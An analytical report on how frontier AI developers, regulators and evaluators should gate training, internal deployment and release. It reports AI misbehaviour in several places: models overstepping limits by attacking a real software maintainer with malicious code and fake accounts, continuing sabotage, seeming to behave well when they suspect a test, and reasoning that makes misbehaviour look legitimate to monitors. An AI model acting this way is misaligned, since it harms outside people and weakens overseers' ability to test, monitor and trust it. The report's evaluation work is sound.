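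A model can therefore be released long before a Risk Report covers it. A report describes the situation on a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a model just after that date and published its next report six months after the last, the model would have been public for about seven months before a report covered it.

Anthropic has partly closed this gap with shorter analyses of individual models. It publishes one when it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public. For internal models, it has 30 days to publish after determining that a model already in use could pose significantly greater risks. The next Risk Report then discusses whether the decision to deploy the model internally still appears reasonable. This review is useful for learning from mistakes, but it happens too late to serve as a gate, which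 requires a decision before the next stage starts.

There are good reasons to report on a calendar. When an earlier version of the policy required evaluations every three months, Anthropic found that its teams were putting frequency ahead of quality. A report on the whole company can also reveal problems that a review of one model would miss, such as a safeguard that has decayed since release or several models that are riskier together. It would be sensible to combine a regular report on the company's total risk with a short written decision on each model, listing what has changed since the last report.

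Anthropic may already make something like that decision internally, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, has to approve relevant development and deployment decisions. But the policy lacks a fixed criterion that outsiders can check. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic commits to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones. The criterion is much looser for a model that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make "a strong argument" that it will not enable or cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises security projects, monitoring of internal development, alignment assessments and reports, but does not unconditionally promise to wait until the argument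 succeeds.

The policy also changes quickly. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions that took effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 was the fifth in under five months. Most of the edits after the first were small, but anyone checking whether Anthropic passed a gate properly still has to find out which version applied that day.

### Google DeepMind and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to a traditional gate. The company defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards, and runs tests designed to give warning before a model reaches one. If a model does reach a level, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body must judge it adequate before general release. The 2025 version extended these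 reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so the company can hold a model at that earlier stage, where this danger is most likely to arise.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has weaker rules, although they are more precise. One criterion in its August 2025 Risk Management Framework was that a model should lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Another was that it should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests xAI had chosen to restrict. Anyone with the results can check these criteria, which is more than can be said for "sufficiently minimized". But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass the first one. A number makes a gate easy to audit and does nothing to make it strict.

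The December 2025 study *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the fullest comparison of such documents, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses, evaluates and responds to risks, and how it governs that process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the difficulty of the standard only partly explains the low scores.

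Almost none of the frameworks set a numerical limit on acceptable risk, specified the capabilities at which development would pause, or included a systematic search for unknown risks. The gates therefore lack a firm criterion, and a company may never test for an ability it did not expect.

The study assessed what companies had written, so its scores don't measure how they behaved; a developer could follow a mediocre framework carefully or ignore a good one. The percentages also depend on the choice of criteria, and there is no particular reason to think a framework scoring 30% makes a company twice as safe as one scoring 15%. The results are becoming dated too, since Anthropic rewrote its policy about three months later.

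### Who recommends, who decides and who can block

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in one report on capabilities and another on safeguards | Internal experts, in a Risk Report |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | No formal body; internal reviewers send comments |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
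| When the board must approve first | Never | When marginal risk plays a major role in the case for going ahead |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board | The policy gives nobody an explicit power to do so |
| When outsiders must review | Never; OpenAI decides case by case | When a report covers a model past the AI research threshold and is significantly redacted, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |

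OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower access. It can't block a decision, and the framework states that it has no power to "filibuster". OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without its participation. Because members depend on leadership for reappointment, they have some reason to agree with it, which makes the record of any disagreement the main protection. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation.

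The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board may reverse a decision. This power is useful only if the board learns of a bad decision in time. Publishing weights cannot be undone, so it would be sensible to require the board's approval beforehand.

The group also depends on OpenAI's preparedness team to gather its evidence, but that team may no longer exist. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, while OpenAI says it still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

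At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must both agree that the risk assessment is adequate and approve the plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. The board and the Trust must approve a Risk Report only if the decision relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. This is a reasonable safeguard against a tempting argument, but executives who want to avoid the extra approval can do so by concluding that the risk is low in absolute terms, a judgment they make themselves.

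Anthropic's staff provide another check. At least 200 employees receive each Risk Report unredacted, and any employee can anonymously report a suspected breach of the policy. Such a report must go to at least one board member if it concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer.

### Outside reviewers and internal auditors

Anthropic's policy requires it to use outside reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust approves the reviewers and can demand a review. The reviewers see almost everything, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

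The board and the Trust ordinarily receive the report after the executives have approved it, and external reviewers receive it within a week of them. The reviewers' criticism can therefore embarrass the company or improve its next decision, but it arrives too late to affect the current one. Anthropic partly acknowledges this problem and plans to work towards completing the external review before the board and the Trust do theirs.

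OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November 2026 in which four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models from a secure environment on site. Chief executive Sam Altman had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but the pilot seems much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The restrictions matter for judging gates because assessors who can't see rejected drafts will struggle to tell whether a gate changed anything.

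Neither company's framework gives an outside reviewer a veto.

Internal auditors could see more than most outsiders. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* proposes giving frontier developers something that banks already have, a team that checks whether the company's controls work and is independent of the managers who run them. The proposal works through four choices:

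- whether auditors examine individual models, the systems around them, or the company's governance as a whole
- whether the auditors are employees, contractors or a mixture
- how often they carry out audits
- how much sensitive information they can see

Employees are easier to trust than contractors with secrets such as model weights and security plans, but their careers depend on the company. Contractors are more independent but may know less about how frontier models work. A team of both seems the best compromise for a safety gate, if it reports to the board rather than to the executive who approves releases.

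Anthropic already commissions a third-party review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers only procedure, so the reviewer can find that the right people signed a Risk Report without asking whether they should have signed it. An internal auditor with a broader scope could compare the decision with the evidence available at the time, and check whether anyone had changed the criterion after it was set.

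### What the law requires before release

The European rules come closest to a legal gate. The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. A developer that signs the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agrees to continue developing, releasing or using such a model only if it has determined the risks are acceptable. It also agrees to send the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases.

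The developer makes that determination itself. The AI Office does not license models, so a developer can release one without waiting for approval. But since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can therefore stop a release, but it has to find a reason and act, whereas a licensing authority could withhold a licence until it saw better evidence.

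In California, SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and any part outsiders played in it. They must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

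SB 53 doesn't let any official stop a release. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is very little for a company like Anthropic, which has $70.7 billion of computing and other purchases due in a single year.

The duty to comply with a published framework could matter more than the fine, because it might turn a broken promise into a breach of the law. Companies have limited this effect by writing separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its duties under SB 53 and the EU AI Act, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the company's own approach and may go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's requirements in separate compliance documents. If a company waived a gate that appeared only in its voluntary framework, a court might find that it had broken no law. An auditor should therefore check whether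 each gate in the voluntary framework also appears in the legal document.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. As in California, the state will be able to punish a developer for failing to report but not to block a model's release.

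### Opening access in steps

A company can also release a model in stages. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that it feared people would use to produce fake news and spam. In February it published the weights of the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, and it published larger versions in May and August. It released the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, in November, after reporting that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

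Each of these steps was irreversible, so the staging worked only because the weaker models came first, giving outside researchers nine months to study them. But when OpenAI promised in February to discuss its strategy again in six months, it set a date for a decision without saying what evidence would settle it. "No strong evidence of misuse" is also a weak criterion if the people looking can't see most of the use, as with downloaded weights.

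In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Unlike the GPT-2 releases, this approach made the full capability available from the start, but only to a small group whose access Anthropic could withdraw. OpenAI takes the same approach with Daybreak, its programme for vetted cyber-defence specialists.

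In June 2026, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to a limited group of customers, and the US government, rather than OpenAI, reportedly decided whether to approve each customer's access. Neither California's law nor New York's gives an official that power.

Customer-by-customer approval depends mainly on evidence about the customer, such as who they are, what they intend to do and how well they protect their accounts. This evidence helps in assessing the risk of misuse, and a government may know things about a customer that OpenAI does not. But evidence about customers can't show whether the model behaves as intended or whether OpenAI can protect the weights from theft, so a model could have an approved list of customers and still not be ready for release.

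## What evidence each gate should require

A developer should need stronger evidence to pass a gate when the next step is harder to reverse. A forecast and a security test may be enough before a training run, because the developer can halt it. Before publishing weights, the developer needs evidence that the model would be acceptable with every safeguard removed.

A reassuring test result can be weaker evidence than it seems, because the testers may not have tried hard enough, the model may have recognised the test, or attackers may have found better methods since. A developer should therefore decide beforehand how it will respond to such a result.

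### Six kinds of evidence

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try hard to bring it out. Doing something dangerous in a test shows that the model can do it, but a failure means little unless the testers gave it good tools, enough attempts and a version that doesn't refuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used permissive conditions for this purpose, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*.

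Evaluators should report their effort along with the score: how long they tested, with which tools, and whether they removed the model's tendency to refuse. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests that auditors check this. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI backs up its automated tests with expert-led "deep dives" to confirm that the tests measure the right things. But even a thorough evaluation covers only the dangers that somebody thought of, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse a system.

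The number of tests matters too. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how far a clean result should shift belief between two possibilities: that a model gives harmful answers at a certain rate, and that it does so half as often. If the higher rate is one in 100, then 458 prompts without a harmful answer cut the odds of that rate tenfold. If the higher rate is below about one in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts don't halve the odds. Ordinary benchmarks are thus informative about common harms and nearly useless for very rare ones, however catastrophic. (The next section covers how to combine several results.)

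Before a large training run there is no model to test, so the developer has to forecast from smaller or earlier models. OpenAI's smaller reinforcement learning runs in August 2026 served this purpose. A forecast gives the developer time to prepare safeguards, but it can't show that an unwanted behavior missing from a small model will also be missing from a large one.

Developers test safeguards by asking people to get around them, which is known as red-teaming. The most useful result is how long this took, because almost any safeguard may fail against someone with unlimited time. The attackers' skill also matters more than the number of attempts. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. Its failure would be as reassuring as about 4,400 clean prompts in a search for a one-in-1,000 harm. Red-teaming can show only that the safeguards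 withstood the methods the red-teamers tried, and many more people will try to get around them after release.

Evidence of aligned behaviour comes from giving a model opportunities to misbehave. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models working as coding assistants in an AI company would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case. When UK AISI later tested whether models would carry on with sabotage attempts, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. Although these tests can reveal a bad tendency, they can't rule one out. UK AISI warned that a sophisticated model might commit sabotage only when it was confident of success, and that the tests might not catch this.

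In a security test, attackers try to steal the weights or break out of the environment that contains the model. Any successful attack reveals a weakness that the developer can fix, but a better attacker might still succeed where these attackers failed. OpenAI is investing in tools that use its own models to attack its research environment continuously.

Results from the previous stage are often the best evidence because they come from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to use them to forecast how an unreleased model will behave. The researchers, at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often the new replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the real rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5,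 the method had correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time.

Its estimates of the rates were rougher, generally within a factor of two to five of the true values. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating called calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. On the researchers' planned statistical test, the GPT-5.4 forecasts also did not beat the assumption that nothing would change from the previous model. The method looks useful for catching common problems before general release, but it can't do much about a catastrophe too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary conversations.

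### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test, the result won't predict its behaviour in use. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, found a pattern consistent with this. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous-task runs where its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the rest. The difference may have another cause, such as the model suspecting a test mainly when the danger was obvious. Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In one run, a model considered that refusing to pour a liquid might be the correct answer, but poured it after guessing that the evaluators probably wanted it to.

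Developers usually check whether a model recognises a test by searching its reasoning for remarks about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often such remarks appear in safety tests and in real use. Real use is a sensible baseline because models sometimes suspect a test when there isn't one. The two rates were similar except in one jailbreak test. But the report acknowledges that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

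Evaluators can also ask a model directly whether it is looking at a test, but the answer depends on how they ask. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt chosen for its strong performance on one model could do little better than chance on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of recognition was measured. So a low recognition score isn't enough to certify a test as valid.

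More realistic tests are a better remedy. In the simulated ChatGPT conversations, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in real use, and far less often than in traditional evaluations. Realistic tests are harder to use for the most dangerous behaviour, because few real conversations give a model the chance to steal weights or attack a network.

### UK AISI's study of its own test incident

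On 28 July 2026, UK AISI noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a routine test of hacking ability. Some of the models had acted against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs.

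Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated person. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026) examined whether an honest mistake could explain the attack. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access, starting just before the model submitted the code. They inserted as many as 16 clarifications into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

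The researchers also paused the replays to question the model. After about four clarifications, it was more likely than not to say that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking when they let it resume the task. Six of the seven models in this comparison showed the same gap between answers and actions. Three of those six showed little or no gap when the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real.

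Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning". The model treated signs that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use one. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which allowed the model to carry on. The researchers suspect that training rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but they had no access to the training data that could confirm this.

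They then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |

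The two zeros have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because of practical obstacles, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might have gone further. Opus 5.5's reasoning mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. But newer Anthropic models also identified their situation as a possible alignment test far more often, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the improvement came from better training or better recognition of tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point.

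One of the figures may be too low because the testing was insufficient. In 153 of its 200 runs, Opus 4.8 filled its context window, the amount of text it can process at once, before the exercise was due to end. The researchers think longer tests might have produced more attacks.

The study shows that before a model is released, evaluators have to watch what it does during long, difficult tasks, because its answers to direct questions don't reliably predict its behavior in them. They also can't assume that a new model will behave like its predecessor. A forecast for GPT-6 Astra based on GPT-5.5 would have been badly wrong. However, Astra's 32% is hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

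Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model states that its surroundings are simulated. They point out that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the surroundings were real. A failure therefore still counts if the model thought it was in a simulation, but a pass counts for less if the model thought it was being tested. This is reasonable at a safety gate because, in July, a model's mistaken belief that its target was simulated did not protect the target.

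Monitoring needs testing too. In one incident at Anthropic, a monitor would probably have missed the misbehaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A developer that relies on reading a model's reasoning should therefore test its monitor on reasoning that is wrong but sounds innocent.

### The burden of proof

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to let a model like Opus 5.5 work unsupervised inside the company, and its only evidence is the result in the table. The model attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, but it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. The decision then depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. The rule "hold if danger is shown" opens the gate, because nobody has seen the model attack anyone, while "hold unless danger is ruled out" keeps it shut, because the developer can't tell from the test whether the model would also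 behave well when it didn't suspect one.

"Hold if danger is shown" also rewards a developer for testing less, while "hold unless danger is ruled out", like Boehm's rule on missing evidence, does not. I think this is the best reason to prefer the stricter rule at most safety gates.

Nobody can prove the absence of danger, so a strict gate might never open. The developer can avoid this by deciding in advance what "ruled out" will mean, for example that a named set of tests, run with a stated amount of effort, must put the risk below a certain level. If the developer can't show that a model is well behaved, it may instead be able to show that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm, or that the model could do little harm with the access it will have.

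For small experiments in a well-isolated environment, the rule "hold if danger is shown" is good enough. The developer can stop these experiments quickly, and requiring strict proof of safety would prevent it from gathering the evidence that later gates need.

OpenAI's rule for models at the High threshold puts the burden of proof on the people who want to deploy, but only once OpenAI decides that a model has reached the threshold. If the company counted doubtful cases as below it, the policy would be less strict than it looks, because it would work as "hold if danger is shown" for the models that are hardest to judge. With Astra, OpenAI did the opposite and applied strict controls because it could not rule out a Critical level of ability, as a later section describes.

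### A safety case for general release

Test results don't rule out a danger by themselves, so the developer has to explain in a safety case why the results justify ruling it out. Under the standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a safety case covers only a particular use and environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes an inability case, an argument that the model can't do the harmful thing, from a control case, an argument that safeguards will prevent it. An inability case is simpler to make, but it fails once the model gains the ability.

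Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a control case for an AI assistant that could help an amateur cause large-scale harm. By an amateur they mean someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their main claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of risk. In simplified form, four claims support it:

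1. Helping amateurs along one known route is the only way the assistant could cause this kind of harm. Experts in the field would have to support this by studying the other routes.
2. The safeguards keep the risk from that route below the limit. The evidence is a red-team exercise and an estimate of how many amateurs would give up.
3. If the risk starts to rise, the developer will notice and correct the problem within a month, before the risk reaches the limit.
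4. The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective for as long as the assistant is available.

The second claim takes the most work to support. Experts write a set of harmful requests, red-teamers try to get useful answers to them, and the developer records how long each person takes. The developer adds the time an attacker would lose to account bans. It then estimates how many amateurs would attempt the harm and how many would succeed, with and without the assistant, and takes the difference as the added risk.

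Each claim gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. The first fails if somebody finds another route. The second depends on the red team being more competent than the amateurs and on the model behaving the same way in the test as in use. It could therefore be wrong if the model recognises when it is being tested. For the third, a reviewer could ask the developer to show that it can fix a weakness within a month.

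A calculation like this can give an exact answer based on guesswork. Clymer and colleagues' risk model relies partly on a survey of expert opinion, and experts may all be wrong in the same direction. But any decision to release a model involves such guesses, and a safety case at least lets others see and change them. I find this defense persuasive if reviewers can see the calculation and try other numbers, but not if the company publishes only the conclusion.

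Another problem is that the developer both writes the case and wants it to succeed. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until that happens, a developer could assign a separate team to write the strongest case against release and give both documents to whoever makes the decision.

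A safety case may also look convincing even when nobody in charge understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose that the decision-maker write a personal statement of understanding, which others can check by asking the decision-maker to explain the case, predict what would happen in new circumstances and respond to challenges. The statement must also say what the decision-maker doesn't understand and whether that matters. The researchers have not tried these checks on anyone, so it isn't yet clear that the checks would expose a decision-maker who had merely rehearsed. Even so, asking the decision-maker to explain the case without notes would take little effort.

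The hardest objection concerns evidence that comes from AI systems themselves. Anthropic's policy anticipates models that do much of the research behind a risk assessment and are also good at deception. For that case, it recommends very high standards of evidence and careful analysis of whether the models could have manipulated the results. The policy describes the problem well but doesn't solve it. Until someone solves it, at least some of the key tests should come from people and tools that the model under review could not have influenced.

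### How long a result lasts

People may discover better ways to use a model even if its weights stay the same. New software can help an old model complete tasks it used to fail, and a new jailbreak can defeat safeguards that passed every earlier test. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* rates assurance about models as the quickest to go out of date and assurance about governance as the slowest.

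Every test result at a gate should have an expiry date, and a major change in tools or attack methods should invalidate it sooner. Clymer and colleagues' red team keeps working after release, and the developer acts when the estimated risk approaches the limit. Auditors can use cryptography to confirm that the released model is the one evaluators tested.

### Gate by gate

Before a large training run, the developer has to judge whether the weights might become worth stealing before its security is ready. The research team should forecast the model's capabilities, since it knows the training plan best, but people outside that team should test the security. The developer should delay the run if the upper end of the forecast reaches a capability threshold for which it has no safeguards. It shouldn't decide on the most likely outcome alone, because a developer can underestimate a model, as OpenAI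 did before the break-in at Hugging Face. The plan should also specify when the run will stop for tests, so that the developer can discover a wrong forecast before the run ends.

The gate before reinforcement learning with tools should mainly require evidence that the environment will contain the model if it misbehaves. OpenAI now designs its controls so that one compromised workload does not by itself open a path to the internet or other internal networks. It monitors the model's actions as well as its reasoning. Security staff or outside specialists should attack the environment and plant examples of known misbehaviour to see how many the monitor catches. A single open escape route or unexplained earlier breach justifies a hold. Good behaviour in smaller runs is useful extra evidence but can't replace containment.

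Internal deployment gives the model access to company code and messages, so the developer needs to know whether it might sabotage or leak them. Anthropic's policy lists the evidence a developer would probably need, including restrictions on the model's access, monitoring, tests of whether the model could commit serious sabotage unnoticed, and evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive people. The alignment team can do most of this work, but outside evaluators should repeat the most important tests because the whole company benefits from having a better model to use. If the model passes but appears to recognise that it is being tested, the developer should delay deployment or limit the model's access so that safety doesn't depend on its good behaviour.

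Limited outside access adds the risk that a customer, or somebody who has stolen a customer's account, will misuse the model. The developer needs to vet its customers and have outside experts test the model's dangerous abilities with refusals removed. It should also review every incident from internal use and rehearse withdrawing access. An unexplained incident or a failed rehearsal should delay outside access. Before the trial starts, the developer should write down which results would prevent general release.

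For general release, the developer needs a full safety case, backed by results from the limited trial. A red team that does not report to the product's managers should test the safeguards. The developer should hold the release if its risk estimate is above the limit, or could rise above it faster than the developer could respond. It should also hold the release if the red team has found a universal jailbreak (a simple method that defeats the safeguards for almost any request) that has not been fixed.

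The same safety case won't work for publishing weights. Claims 3 and 4 are false from the first day, because the developer can no longer correct a weakness within a month or keep its safeguards in place. Before publishing, it has to have specialists remove the model's refusals and fine-tune it for dangerous tasks, as an attacker might, and then test the result. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a safeguard that partly survives publication. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that this was effective in open-weight protein models but might not withstand fine-tuning. If the specialists can restore a dangerous ability, or nobody has asked them to try, the developer should hold off on publishing. It should also leave a wide margin for error, since attackers will have years to find better methods.

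In the table, entries that name a source summarise that source's practice or proposal, and entries marked † are the author's synthesis.

| Gate before | Question | Evidence | Who produces it | What forces a hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | Could the weights become worth stealing before security is ready? † | Forecasts from smaller models and security tests † | Research team for the forecast, separate testers for security † | A Critical model without sufficient safeguards (OpenAI); a forecast whose upper end reaches an unprepared threshold † |
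| Reinforcement learning with tools | Will the environment contain a misbehaving model? † | Isolation, monitoring and smaller runs (OpenAI) | Security staff or outside attackers † | An open escape route or an unexplained breach † |
| Internal deployment | Could the model sabotage or leak the company's work? † | Access limits, monitoring, and tests of the ability and inclination to do harm (Anthropic) | Alignment team, with outside evaluators repeating key tests † | Signs of sabotage, or a pass by a model that recognises tests, unless access is narrow † |
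| Limited outside access | Can the developer detect misuse and withdraw access quickly? † | Customer vetting, expert capability tests, internal incident records and a rehearsal † | Developer and outside experts † | An unexplained incident or a failed rehearsal † |
| General release | Do the safeguards keep misuse below the limit? (Clymer and colleagues) | Red-team times and a risk estimate (Clymer and colleagues); results of the limited trial † | Threat experts and a paid red team (Clymer and colleagues) | Estimated risk above the limit (Clymer and colleagues); an unfixed universal jailbreak † |
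| Publication of weights | Is the model acceptable with every safeguard removed? † | Capability tests after hostile fine-tuning † | Outside fine-tuning specialists † | A dangerous ability that specialists can restore, or no attempt to restore it † |

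## Calculating when the evidence is enough

The decision to open a gate is yes or no, even though the evidence for it comes in degrees. Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria, which can kill quickly, even when the patient probably doesn't have it, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy. How sure the doctor needs to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

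### The threshold rule

Two physicians, Pauker and Kassirer, turned this reasoning into a formula for the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate and extend. A similar formula works for a gate, with a hold in place of the treatment. It needs three quantities:

- *p* is the probability, given all the evidence so far, that the model is dangerous at the level of access this gate would open.
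- *B* is the benefit of opening the gate now instead of holding, if the model is safe. It includes the value to users as well as the company's income.
- *L* is the net loss from opening the gate now instead of holding, if the model is dangerous. It includes harm to everyone, not only to the company.

Opening the gate gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*. On average it beats holding when (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, which rearranges to:

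*p* / (1 − *p*) < *B* / *L*

The left side is the odds that the model is dangerous, so the developer should go ahead when those odds are below the benefit divided by the loss. As a probability, the limit is *B* / (*B* + *L*). If the loss is nine times the benefit, the gate should open only when the chance of danger is below 10%. Money already spent on the model shouldn't be counted in *B* or *L*, because holding won't bring it back.

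The loss depends on who can use the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply a model's estimated harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for vetted customers, and possibly higher for published weights. A model can therefore pass the gate for release to vetted customers but fail the gate for public access.

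Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the loss. Suppose a dangerous model could help with an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, and there is a one-in-ten chance that anyone would carry it out. If *p* is the chance that the model has the ability, *L* is $100 million, but if *p* is the chance that the attack happens, *L* is the full $1 billion. A developer that used the chance of an attack as *p* and $100 million as *L* would count the one-in-ten chance twice and understate the risk tenfold.

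### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 models that look alike before testing, of which 100 are dangerous. Each model then has a 10% chance of being dangerous before it is tested, which is called the prior. A test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, so 20 dangerous models and 810 safe ones pass. A model that passes therefore has a 20 in 830, or 2.4%, chance of being dangerous.

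If the loss is 10 times the benefit, as it might be for limited access, the limit is 1/11, or 9.1%, and one pass is enough to open the gate. If the loss is 100 times the benefit, as it might be for general release, the limit is 1/101, or 0.99%, and the gate stays shut.

A second test with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are independent of the first one's, would pass 4 of the 20 remaining dangerous models and 729 of the 810 safe ones. The chance that a model passing both tests is dangerous would fall to 0.55%, which is low enough to open the gate to general release.

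| Evidence | Dangerous models left | Safe models left | Chance of danger | Limited access (limit 9.1%) | General release (limit 0.99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 900 | 10% | Shut | Shut |
| One pass | 20 | 810 | 2.4% | Opens | Shut |
| Two passes, independent tests | 4 | 729 | 0.55% | Opens | Opens |
| Two passes, overlapping tests | 16 | 729 | 2.1% | Opens | Shut |

In the last row, the second test shares the first one's blind spots and passes 80% of the dangerous models that the first one missed. The second test may be just as accurate as the first when used alone, but passing it after the first lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 2.4% to 2.1%.

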